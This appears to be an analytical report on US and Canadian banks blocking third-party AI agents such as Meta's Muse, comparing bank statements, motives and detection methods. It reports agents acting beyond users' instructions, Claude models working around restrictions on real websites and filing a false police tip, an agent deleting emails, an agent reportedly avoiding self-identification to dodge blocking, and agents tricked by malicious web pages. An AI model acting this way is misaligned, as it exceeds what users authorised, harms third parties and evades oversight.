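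The bank also can't easily treat Muse differently for having these controls. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, says in *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* that it asked Muse why it doesn't identify itself to websites, and that one reason Muse gave was that disclosure would get it blocked. A language model's explanation of its own design is weak evidence of why Meta built it that way. But if Muse doesn't identify itself, even a bank that trusted Sentinel completely would have trouble telling Muse apart from an agent with no such check.

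A different kind of login could provide some of the missing information. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a short-lived credential that identifies the agent, the person it is acting for and the task, and expires by the time the task ends. A bank could then refuse a transfer if the customer had only asked the agent to check a balance. The credential still wouldn't prove that the customer had read an approval prompt.

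For that, the bank would have to ask her directly, for example by showing the amount and the recipient in its own app. A code sent by text message is weaker evidence if she passes it on to Muse. It shows that someone with her phone helped with the login, but not which transfer she meant to approve.

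## What US banks reported and what they restricted

Less than six weeks after Muse came out, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Charles Schwab and Citigroup had all announced limits on outside agents. They did so before Axios reported on 22 October that agents were already operating inside customers' accounts at major US banks, though much of the later coverage treated the restrictions and the Axios findings as one story.

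The banks' restrictions also differ. A bank can block an agent from logging in, let it log in but refuse its payments, change the terms customers agree to, or just warn customers not to share their passwords. Some of the evidence comes from chief executives speaking to investors, and some from unnamed sources in news reports.

### Warnings before the restrictions

Bankers were worried about AI agents before Muse existed. At a conference in Orlando, panelists warned that banks had built their fraud defenses for humans, not for agents using a customer's own login, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. One speaker ran enterprise payments at Truist, a large regional bank.

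On 24 September, a coalition of global banks warned that AI shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). The warning was about card purchases, not agents that access bank accounts.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, raised a different worry at an event in Chicago in early October. He said people assume that an AI will act properly on their behalf, but it may not. The remark appears in a South Korean story by 김 (2026), *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*.

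### JPMorgan's block on agents with passwords

On JPMorgan's earnings call on 13 October, Dimon said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because this was too risky for clients and for JPMorgan. "You don't want rogue agents," he added (Hong, 2026). He was warning of a danger, not reporting something an agent had done at JPMorgan. He also said the bank was building its own tools, so it may let some agents in later.

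On the same call, chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum gave a narrower description, saying JPMorgan blocks some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). He called credential sharing insecure.

A JPMorgan spokeswoman described a broader rule to CNBC, saying that the bank blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Her wording could cover the card purchases that Koh and Chee say JPMorgan blocks. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that "when we detect" an agent trying to enter an account with a customer's credentials, "we do not allow it".

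These statements are consistent if JPMorgan's rule covers every outside agent but its technology recognizes only some of them. This is an inference from the words "when we detect." The spokeswoman also described a block already in place, so JPMorgan may have started blocking agents before Dimon mentioned it to investors.

JPMorgan's Dimon and Barnum also warned customers that they could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, later told Axios that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

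### Bank of America, Schwab and Citi

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, told CNBC on 14 October that a human should authorize a payment before money leaves an account. He didn't want customers coming to the bank to say that an agent had moved their money and they didn't know why or where, according to 凤凰网's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), a Chinese news story.

Bank of America was also working out who would be liable for payments that agents authorize. In the meantime, it is limiting agents' access to deposits, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report.

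Moynihan was clearer about payments than about logins. According to the Chinese story, he only hinted that the bank was restricting access. His reported words would allow an agent to read a balance, or even prepare a transfer, if the customer approved the transfer before the money moved. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) goes further, listing Bank of America among four firms that reject agents that use a customer's login.

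Schwab is a brokerage, so its clients' accounts hold investments as well as cash. On 15 October, its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said Schwab was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to log in for clients. He repeated this at a conference for financial advisors on 28 October and said Schwab uses technology to stop the agents.

Schwab allows some use of language models. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), on the same day as Wurster's first statement, Schwab outlined a small trial in which traders can connect one AI model through a channel Schwab controls. Schwab handles the login, and the model can't move clients' funds. Wurster said some clients already trade through language models. A model might therefore sell a client's shares but be unable to send the proceeds to another bank.

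Citi said in a statement that it does not allow third-party agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms. Customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access. The press had published the statement by 17 October, five days before the Axios report. Citi did not say in the statement how it recognizes agents or how many it has stopped.

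### Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo

Morgan Stanley's block became public through the Axios report, in which Mills cites sources familiar with the decision who said the bank had begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms. A day later, Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reported the same block, citing a person familiar with the matter. Neither report gives a start date, so the block could have begun before 22 October.

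There is less evidence that Wells Fargo blocked agents. Mills lists the bank among those "racing to contain agent risks", but not among those restricting agents. Wells Fargo's new terms mainly affect who pays when an agent moves money wrongly.

Mills also reports that banks are having to block agents and rapidly rewrite their terms of service because bots are hard to tell from humans, but doesn't say which banks are taking which step. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* attributes both steps to Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. The Axios report doesn't support this for all four.

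| Firm | Agent logins | Moving money | Terms or warnings | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks those it detects | Blocks outside agents acting for retail customers | Warned customers about sharing passwords and about liability | Dimon and Barnum, 13 October; spokespeople |
| Bank of America | Hinted at limits | Wants a human to authorize payments | Working on liability rules | Moynihan, 14 October |
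| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents | Not allowed, even through its approved connection | Called agent logins unsafe for clients | Wurster, 15 October |
| Citi | Not allowed | Not allowed directly on its platforms | No specific change reported | Company statement, by 17 October |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents | No separate rule reported | No specific change reported | Unnamed sources, 22 October |
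| Wells Fargo | Block not confirmed | Block not confirmed | New terms | Unnamed sources on its concerns, 22 October |

The evidence for the restrictions at JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi is stronger than the evidence for Morgan Stanley's because it comes from spokespeople. Two outlets reported Morgan Stanley's restrictions, but that reporting relies on anonymous sourcing. A spokesperson speaks for the bank even when a story leaves out the person's name, while a bank can later disown what an anonymous source said.

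### The deposits that agents might move

The main reason banks gave the public for the restrictions was to protect customers. They also told regulators that agents might move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest.

The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could automatically move spare cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking would earn $10 a year at the average rate and $400 at 4%. Many people don't bother to move the money themselves, but an agent could do it every month.

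JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings, according to Albu. Slok's concern was wider, because banks use these cheap deposits to make loans.

Banks would therefore have a financial reason to stop agents from moving money even if every agent worked perfectly. Their security concerns may also be valid. A ban on transfers by agents serves both interests, so the ban alone doesn't show which mattered more to a bank. JPMorgan is also developing its own cash-sweeping service, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS.

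A person familiar with the discussions told the *Financial Times* that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials thought the law might need to specify how customers authorize agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

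### What Axios reported on 22 October

Mills's report was the first of these to describe agents already inside customers' accounts. Her sources said that major banks were detecting third-party agents there, and that customers had generally given these agents permission and their login details. Most banks' guidelines require customers to log in themselves, so an agent that logs in for them breaks those rules even if it does what the customer wants.

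In other instances, according to the same unnamed people, some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills also reports that many banks can't generally tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Such a bank would find it hard to establish that an agent had ignored its user.

One official said the industry had grave concerns about what agents might do with access, and executives called the situation horrifying. Some banks were planning for the aftermath of a serious incident, including how to restore customers' access quickly. None of these accounts describes a serious incident that had already happened.

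Morgan Stanley's spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed instances of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This can be true even though Mills wrote that some of the banks were aware of unauthorized access. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) points out that she didn't say which ones. Morgan Stanley could have blocked agents as a precaution.

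The denial also depends on what "rogue" means. If a client gives an agent a password and the agent only reads a balance, the bank might not call that agent rogue. Dunya News's unnamed source made a slightly broader denial, saying that Morgan Stanley had seen no "unauthorized or rogue" agents. Neither statement rules out an agent that the bank failed to recognize.

The word "unauthorized" also causes confusion. Axios uses it for agents that lack the bank's approval, including agents that customers have given access. But a person in the banking industry told Dunya News that a transaction can't count as unauthorized if the customer shared the login, a definition that depends on the customer's permission instead. Readers can therefore mistake a headline about unauthorized agents for a report of theft when it is about customers using an app they chose.

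Reuters said it could not immediately verify the Axios report. Dunya News's sources separately supported part of it, saying that customers had shared logins with agents and that banks had been blocking the agents. Dunya News relied on Axios for the claim that agents acted independently of instructions.

Other outlets made the findings sound firmer. Tom's Hardware wrote that some agents were attempting to make transactions, but Mills wrote only that they attempted "actions". 김 named JPMorgan among the banks that had detected agents inside accounts, which Mills did not. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) linked the growing popularity of agents such as Muse to "unauthorized activities" that banks were seeing, although the Axios report doesn't mention Muse.

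### Permitted agents that break the bank's rules

Suppose a customer gives Muse her Citi password and asks whether her paycheck has arrived. If the login works, Muse reads the balance and tells her. She has broken Citi's rule against agent logins, but Muse has followed her instructions and nobody has lost money.

There is good evidence that customers try to have AI agents log in to their accounts. Wurster described agents attempting to log in for Schwab's clients, and the sources for both Axios and Dunya News said customers had shared their passwords. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said that "in a lot of cases" customers were simply giving a login to an agent the bank hadn't had a chance to vet.

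The bank has reasons to block the agent even when the agent behaves well. The bank hasn't tested it, and the password the agent uses also allows transfers. Neither reason is evidence that the agent has done harm.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Suppose the same customer asks Muse only to check her balance, and Muse also moves $500 from savings to checking because it infers that a bill is due. She gave it access to the account but didn't ask for the transfer. This is closer to Dimon's worry in Chicago about an AI that doesn't act as its user expects.

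The only direct evidence that something like this happened at US banks comes from Axios's unnamed sources, who gave no example of a completed transfer. Moving the $500 might also have been part of the job. If the customer had told Muse to "make sure I never pay an overdraft fee", she might have been pleased that it moved the money. The bank has no record of what she asked for, so it couldn't tell whether Muse was following her instructions.

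Better evidence that agents can do this comes from outside banking. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

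In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic can establish that an action was unintended much more reliably than a bank can, because it has access to records of what its model received and did. Its report makes the banks' concern plausible, but it isn't evidence about Muse, which runs on a different company's model with its own safeguards. The report doesn't show that an agent misused anyone's bank account, and it can't show how often a customer's agent would make such a mistake in ordinary use.

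### Criminals' agents

A criminal could also run his own agent. He might buy a stolen bank password and have the agent log in, add a recipient and send $2,000 without the account holder's knowledge. In this case the agent may follow the criminal's instructions perfectly.

Hong describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security group, about a criminal campaign. Three open-source AI agents allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. According to the note, criminals are already using AI agents this way against retailers.

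The campaign shows that criminals can use agents to steal financial data. But the agents broke into organizations' systems, which is different from logging in to a customer's bank account with her password, so the campaign provides little evidence about the agents that banks found in October.

One bank executive told Axios that his bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorized an agent or the agent had gone rogue and gained access to an account. A bank could therefore count a customer's authorized agent and a criminal's agent as the same kind of incident. The executive's comment doesn't establish that a criminal's agent got into an account.

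It makes sense for a bank that can't tell customers' agents from thieves to block both, but a customer who wants her agent to pay a bill would still reasonably object to being treated the same way as a thief.

### Counts and losses

Schwab came closest to publishing a count. Wurster told the conference on 28 October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" in a week, and that Schwab was blocking those attempts. Fifty attempts a week is about seven a day, at a firm with tens of millions of client accounts.

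The figure's scope isn't entirely clear. PYMNTS applies "dozens of times a week" to Muse specifically. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Wurster's Bloomberg TV interview, reports dozens of attempts a week, not yet hundreds, by agents in general. Both can be true only if few agents were trying, or if the number of attempts rose between the interview and the conference.

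The number of customers may be smaller still, because one customer could account for several attempts. An agent that a website turns away can try again, as Muse did in the Singapore test. The figure also leaves out agents that Schwab failed to recognize, so the number that got through could be larger or smaller than the one Wurster gave.

Wurster took the low numbers as good news, saying few clients seemed interested in giving agents their credentials. He had a reason to reassure people. According to Cohen, fear of Muse had helped push Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session. Wurster's figure is still more useful than the unnamed executives' descriptions because it shows roughly how much one firm had detected.

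None of the six firms is known to have published a case involving a named customer, or the amount anyone lost because of an agent. American Banker's article cites the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that US consumers reported in 2024, but that total covers fraud in general and predates Muse. Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that by late November, major banks were warning customers that they could be financially responsible for agents' mistakes, but these warnings don't show that anyone has lost money.

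## What Canadian banks banned, and why Muse was named

Canada's restrictions began about two weeks after the first American ones, when Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, told its staff on 27 October that it would block third-party AI agents. By 29 October, Bank of Montreal (BMO), Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) and TD Bank had said they would block agents too.

The banks mostly talked about AI agents in general, though news stories often presented these decisions as bans on Muse. Only RBC is known to have discussed Muse specifically before it acted.

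### From a television interview to a ban at RBC

RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, raised the possibility of a block on Bloomberg TV in the week of 19 October. *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported on 22 October that the bank was considering blocking Muse from customer information but hadn't made a final decision.

Chouiekh also interviewed Bruce Ross, RBC's head of AI, for The Logic, a Canadian business publication. Ross said RBC wouldn't let agents like Muse into its systems without sufficient safeguards. He said the bank also had to be sure it could prevent unauthorized activity by agents, and had to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. These sound like conditions for eventually letting agents in. An RBC spokesperson declined to tell Chouiekh what a ban would look like or how the bank could enforce one.

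Naim Kazmi, who runs technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, who runs personal banking, announced the decision in a memo to all staff on Tuesday, 27 October. That evening, McKay wrote on LinkedIn that "nothing is more important than the security of client information". RBC confirmed the memo to Bloomberg, and the Chinese site 凤凰网 summarized Bloomberg's story the next morning.

RBC spokesperson Jeff Lanthier confirmed the block more widely on Wednesday, in a statement that appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026), a Canadian Press story. He acknowledged that the ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools. *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (Forster, 2026) dates RBC's announcement to the 27th and links to a customer page on the bank's website. Both dates could be right if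 RBC published the page on Tuesday the 27th and answered reporters the next day.

### The reasons in RBC's memo

Kazmi and Nielsen wrote that RBC made its decision after a comprehensive security review of the technology and its capabilities, and that letting personal agents into the bank's systems could create unacceptable risks for clients. According to 凤凰网, their two examples were agents "acting beyond customer expectations" and exposure to legal liability.

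The first phrase is well chosen. Suppose a client tells Muse to pay off her credit card, and Muse takes the $3,000 from savings she had set aside for a tax bill. She asked for the payment, so it would be odd to call it unauthorized, but she didn't expect the money to come from there. A bank that worried only about agents disobeying instructions would miss this case.

It's less clear what they meant by liability, which could fall on the client or on RBC. Under the guarantee in RBC's *Always Practice Safe Banking*, the bank reimburses customers who can show that they were victims of fraud or that someone coerced them by trickery, as long as they report it immediately and cooperate. It's uncertain whether the guarantee applies when a malicious web page tricks a customer's agent rather than the customer. RBC might well prefer to keep agents out rather than argue that question in court.

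The memo describes what agents could do but doesn't mention anything one had done. CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, asked the country's major banks whether they had seen activity like that in the Axios report, and none answered, according to TVB USA's *加拿大多間銀行禁止 AI 代理存取客戶帳戶 提醒切勿向 AI 透露密碼* (2026). There is no public evidence that an agent had misused a Canadian customer's account before the bans, though the banks' silence doesn't rule it out.

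### BMO, CIBC, TD, Scotiabank and National Bank

BMO was the next bank to comment. Its spokesperson, John Fenton, told the Canadian Press on 28 October that, to protect clients, BMO does not permit AI agents to access its digital properties or carry out transactions. He gave no start date, so the rule may have been new that week or already in place.

TD and CIBC hadn't commented when the Canadian Press published its story that afternoon. A day later, TVB USA listed both, along with RBC and BMO, as banks that would bar third-party agents from direct access to customers' accounts. TD also told customers never to reveal their passwords to an AI agent or anyone else. According to Forster, TD published a fuller announcement on 4 November, a week after its initial response.

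Scotiabank took a softer position, saying it would limit AI agents' access to its platforms while it monitored the concerns. It didn't specify the limits, which could range from slowing an agent down to refusing transfers. The wording also lets the bank change its policy without reversing a ban.

National Bank's position is unclear. The Canadian Press was waiting for its comment on 28 October, and TVB USA doesn't mention it. *Canada’s Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (Strickland, 2026), a Newfoundland radio station's story from 12 November, names the same four banks as before: RBC, TD, CIBC and BMO. Of the country's six biggest banks, four have a stated block, one has a limit and one has no known policy.

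### What the bans cover

RBC's ban applies to direct access to its "authenticated" digital properties, the pages clients log in to reach, including online banking. It therefore covers an agent that logs in with a client's password, but it doesn't obviously cover one that buys boots with an RBC credit card, since that agent never opens RBC's site. Fenton's wording for BMO is broader because he mentioned transactions as well as access, though he may have meant only transactions within BMO's own website and app.

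Several of these banks were already preparing for agents to pay by card. BMO, CIBC, RBC, Scotiabank and TD had joined Agentic Ready, a Visa program in which banks use live cards and real merchants to test payments started by agents. Wealth Professional's *Would you let a bot trade your stocks* says the tests include enrolling a card and authorizing a transaction. BMO told its customers that Visa was working with it on privacy, security and consumer protection. So the banks that shut agents out of online banking had no general objection to agents spending customers' money. Visa's program lets a bank check the agent and the payment as they arrive, which the bank can't do when software types in a customer's password.

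The ban also treats agents differently from older software that logs in the same way. Many Canadian financial apps rely on screen scraping, which means logging in with the customer's password and copying information from the bank's pages. Some large banks' terms forbid this, but according to Chouiekh, banks have generally been reluctant to block it outright because many customers depend on the apps.

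Canada lacks the comprehensive open banking rules that would give budgeting apps another way to access accounts. Even its proposed rules cover only access to data, not payment authorization. RBC's announcement covered AI agents, not budgeting apps, so a client's old app might still log in with the same password that Muse can't use. The difference makes some sense, since a budgeting app generally copies balances, while an agent might move money on its own.

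### Who used Muse's name

Reporters, rather than the banks, named Muse in most of the coverage. Lagerquist (2026), in *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, wrote that the four banks would block agents "like Meta's popular Muse assistant". Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* also uses Muse as its example. Neither article attributes the mention of Muse to a bank. The Canadian Press story, which quotes the banks' statements most directly, never mentions Muse.

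RBC is harder to classify. Chouiekh and 凤凰网 both report that McKay spoke about Muse, but his interviewer may have brought it up first. The reference to agents "like" Muse in Ross's interview is Chouiekh's paraphrase. 凤凰网 writes that the memo blocked third-party agents, "including Meta's Muse", but that wording could come from Kazmi and Nielsen or from a journalist explaining the memo. Lanthier's statement the next day referred to third-party personal AI agents.

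In the United States, the Axios report of 22 October doesn't name Muse, and the bank executives' reported statements were general. Some headlines also left Muse out, including *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026). Other outlets added Muse when they retold the story.

| Firm | Who used the name Muse | What the firm's own statement covered |
|---|---|---|
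| RBC | McKay, in reports of his interview, though the interviewer may have raised it; reporters | Third-party personal AI agents |
| BMO | Reporters | AI agents |
| CIBC | Reporters | Third-party AI agents |
| TD | Reporters | Third-party AI agents |
| Scotiabank | Reporters | AI agents, with limits instead of a ban |
| National Bank | Nobody, as far as is known | No known statement |
| JPMorgan Chase | Reporters | Outside agents |
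| Bank of America | Reporters, writing about US banks generally | Payments that no human has authorized |
| Charles Schwab | Reporters, who applied its count of login attempts to Muse | Unauthorized agents |
| Citi | Reporters, writing about US banks generally | Third-party agents and assistants |
| Morgan Stanley | Reporters, writing about US banks generally | "Rogue" agents, in a denial that it had seen any |
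| Wells Fargo | Reporters, writing about US banks generally | No known statement on blocking agents |

Naming Muse also caused some confusion about what it does. TVB USA grouped Muse with ChatGPT and described both as services that can watch a customer's balances and give advice on spending. That fairly describes the read-only connection through Plaid, but it barely explains why a bank would object. Strickland, by contrast, wrote that Muse can withdraw money, transfer funds and pay bills. Meta hadn't advertised any of these abilities for bank accounts, and in the Singapore newspaper's December test Muse got only as far as a bank's login page.

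### Muse, Dots, OpenClaw and ChatGPT

OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in the same month as Muse, and they could also have worried banks in October. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), Dots can browse the web without being prompted, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. As described, these capabilities are very close to Muse's, and nothing in RBC's wording would exempt Dots.

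Dots had a much narrower release, though. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and didn't open it to people paying $20 a month until 2 December, after all the bank announcements. Anyone in Canada with a phone could try Muse for free from 18 September.

OpenClaw came out before either of them and could do real damage, as when it deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox. But it is open-source software that people have to set up themselves, which limits its audience, so a bank would have seen it as a risk limited to hobbyists. ChatGPT had an enormous audience, but its Plaid connection only let it read account data.

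Muse was unusual in combining a mass audience with a browser that could use people's logins. Either feature alone already existed elsewhere.

### Explanations for the name

Muse probably got much of its attention because of its price and ease of use. No bank gave this as a reason, but it fits the fact that Dots, which has similar abilities, got far less notice in the Canadian coverage. It also explains why reporters would choose Muse as their example, since readers were more likely to have heard of it or to have it.

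The evidence on fast uptake is mixed. Zuckerberg announced the figure of ten million users on 21 October, the same week as McKay's interview, but gave no number for Canada. If Canadians had signed up at the same rate as Americans, they would account for about a million of those users, though Muse had been available to them for a shorter time. Only some of those people bank with RBC, and fewer still would have tried to give Muse their bank password. Lanthier spoke of a small portion of clients. RBC may have been worried about how fast that portion would grow, but this is an inference.

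The browser is the explanation closest to the reasons banks gave. RBC objected to agents getting direct access to the pages behind its login, and Ross told Chouiekh he was concerned about agents moving money. Both concerns apply to Muse because it can use a password it has stored, but they apply equally to any other agent that can log in. The browser therefore explains why RBC would block Muse, but not why people talked about Muse rather than Dots.

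Meta's record on privacy might explain why Muse was named. In 2019, when the company was still called Facebook, the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion over its handling of users' data. Someone who would trust a small software company with a bank password might hesitate to give it to Meta. But no bank is known to have cited Meta's privacy record. McKay wrote in his LinkedIn post that "trust will matter as much as capability" if AI is to spread through the economy, but he didn't name Meta. RBC's decision doesn't fit this explanation very well either, because it blocked all AI agents, when a bank mainly concerned about Meta could have blocked only Meta's.

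RBC's older rivalry with tech companies is another plausible motive for the ban, though there is no direct evidence for it and RBC didn't mention competition when it announced the ban. The Logic's *FANGs forays into banking seen as threat by RBC’s CEO*, an undated briefing, reports McKay's complaint to investors that Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google were "getting between us and the moments of truth of our customers". He accused them of taking what they learned about those customers and selling search and advertising data back to the banks. An agent would come between a bank and its customers even more directly. A client who asks Muse which credit card to use may never open RBC's app, and may end up with another bank's card.

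### Did Muse's launch cause the restrictions?

The timing suggests that it did. JPMorgan's announcement came five weeks after Muse's American release, and RBC's memo came less than six weeks after the Canadian release. The evidence is strongest for RBC, because its chief executive said the bank was considering a block on Muse about a week before the bank announced a block that covered it.

None of the known statements singles out Muse as the only agent affected, which suggests the banks had a wider concern. Muse may still have prompted the bans, since a bank reacting to one agent would have good reason to write a rule that also covered later ones. But the rules would make sense even if Meta had never released Muse.

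The banks had also expected customers to start using agents. On 4 June, three months before Muse came out, BMO's chief AI officer, Kristin Milchanowski, predicted that customers would have agents shopping or investing for them within six months, according to CCentral's *Companies preparing for how AI may shift habits for investors, shoppers* (2026). Wealth Professional reported that a TD survey of more than 2,500 consumers found that use of AI for personal finance had risen from 10% to 55% in a year. Much of that was presumably people asking a chatbot for advice, which doesn't require a bank login.

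Warnings about agents' behavior go back further. In American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*, from around March, a speaker warned that agents could reach tools they shouldn't, "not because they're trying to be nefarious", but to get the job done. RBC's memo raised a very similar fear. The Canadian bank regulator's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advised banks to monitor agents and require approval for high-risk actions, though this advice was about agents that banks run themselves.

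Objections to password sharing are even older and don't depend on AI. The Logic reported that the Canadian Bankers Association, which represents the banks, had already said it supported a ban on screen scraping. On its American website, TD warned customers that an outside app with their login would have access to all their online banking information. The federal government's *Artificial intelligence in banking* told Canadians to avoid sharing sensitive financial information when using AI.

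These warnings show that the reasons for a ban existed before September, but not why the bans came in October. Banks had tolerated screen scraping for years while officially disliking it, and BMO didn't announce that it would turn agents away when Milchanowski made the prediction in June. The arrival of a free agent that millions of people had installed may well be what moved the banks from disapproval to blocking.

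There are other possible explanations. MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) links the Canadian blocks to American banks' reports of unauthorized activity. If this means the Axios report, it can't be what first prompted RBC, because McKay had discussed a possible block earlier that week, though it could still have helped to settle the decision. The announcements by JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi between 13 and 17 October are a better explanation. They came just before McKay's interview and made it easier for a Canadian bank to refuse agents without looking unusually hostile to new technology.

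RBC's ban may have influenced the other Canadian banks more than Muse did. BMO, CIBC, TD and Scotiabank all stated their positions after the ban became public, when reporters were asking every large bank about its plans. None is known to have said that Muse prompted its policy, and BMO may not have changed its policy.

Muse's launch therefore probably triggered RBC's decision, but it can't be called the cause of the restrictions as a whole. Dots had launched in the same month, other agents were following, and the banks' objection to software that logs in with a customer's password would have applied to all of them. Without Muse, the bans might have come some months later, and news coverage might have named Dots instead.

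### Meta's response

Stories by The Canadian Press, TVB USA and Strickland contain no comment from Meta, and it is unclear whether the company responded to the Canadian banks elsewhere. On 21 October, six days before RBC's memo, Meta's finance chief said agents would stop trying to use every website "like a human". This suggests that Meta saw logging in through a browser as temporary, but Muse was still doing it in the December test at OCBC.

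## How a bank detects and blocks an agent

To enforce a ban on AI agents, a bank has to recognize them among millions of ordinary logins. Muse is easier to spot than some agents because it connects from the cloud. But the signs a bank uses to detect agents also fit some human customers, and the bank can't tell from those signs whether a customer wanted a particular transfer.

### The right password, but not the customer

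Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said in Orlando that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems could tell their activity from his, American Banker reports. An agent that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer.

Fraud systems compare a login with the customer's earlier ones to estimate how likely it is that a thief has the password. A customer's own agent is neither the customer nor a thief. Blocking it locks out a tool the customer chose, but if the system treats it as the customer, it accepts everything the agent does, including a payment that a malicious web page tricked the agent into making.

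Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant, who spoke on the same panel, said a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A password gives only weak evidence about the human and none about the rest. She also said that some banks' aging systems check identity only at login, so they could miss a change of user halfway through a session.

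### Network address

Every connection comes from a network address, which shows roughly where it originates and which company runs that part of the network. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse's traffic came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. The figures come from DataDome, which sells bot detection and counted 29.1 million requests from Muse on its network between 22 September and 3 October. The sample suggests that a little under 1% of these requests went to login pages. The data covers websites in general, so it doesn't show how often Muse tried to enter a bank.

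A cloud address is good evidence that the connection doesn't come directly from the customer's phone or home computer. But the person connecting could be using a VPN, which routes traffic through another company's servers, or working for a firm that sends all its traffic through the cloud. Older budgeting apps that log in with a customer's password may also connect from cloud servers, so a bank that blocked all cloud addresses could cut them off by accident.

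Banks can also look for "impossible travel", meaning two logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents*, by Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, describes this as one of dozens of checks that in effect test whether the user is human. A customer who checks her balance in Toronto just before Muse logs in from a distant data center would fail it, as would a couple who share a login while one of them is abroad.

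### Browser and device

A browser normally identifies itself in a line of text called the user-agent string, which any program can copy. DataDome's *AI traffic report* counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's web crawlers, the most impersonated agent in its data. Websites often can't verify honest agents either. In February, 80% of AI agents relied on this kind of text instead of a method that websites can verify, according to DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026).

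Banks can also use device fingerprinting, which combines details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts into a profile. An unfamiliar profile may mean the customer is on a new machine, and some combinations of details are typical of a virtual computer. Neither finding proves that an agent is present. A customer can have an unfamiliar profile because they are using a new phone, a library computer or a browser that hides these details for privacy. Others use a virtual computer every day because their employer provides one for work.

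### Pace and pattern of actions

Some systems compare mouse movements and keystroke timing with what is normal for people. An agent may fill in a form faster than anyone could type, or move the pointer without the small detours a person's hand makes. These are signs of software, but not necessarily of an AI agent.

Users of assistive software are most at risk of being mistaken for an agent when a bank judges customers by how they type and move the mouse. A blind customer with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, usually navigates by keyboard and may never touch a mouse. Dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once. Someone who controls a computer with a single switch or with eye movements also enters information at an unusual rhythm. A password manager fills in the login form almost instantly. A bank that blocked all of these people would harm some of the customers who most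 need online banking because they find it hard to get to a branch.

The time of day doesn't help a bank much in detecting Muse. DataDome found that Muse's daily traffic followed the pattern of people's activity, which makes sense for an agent that runs people's errands.

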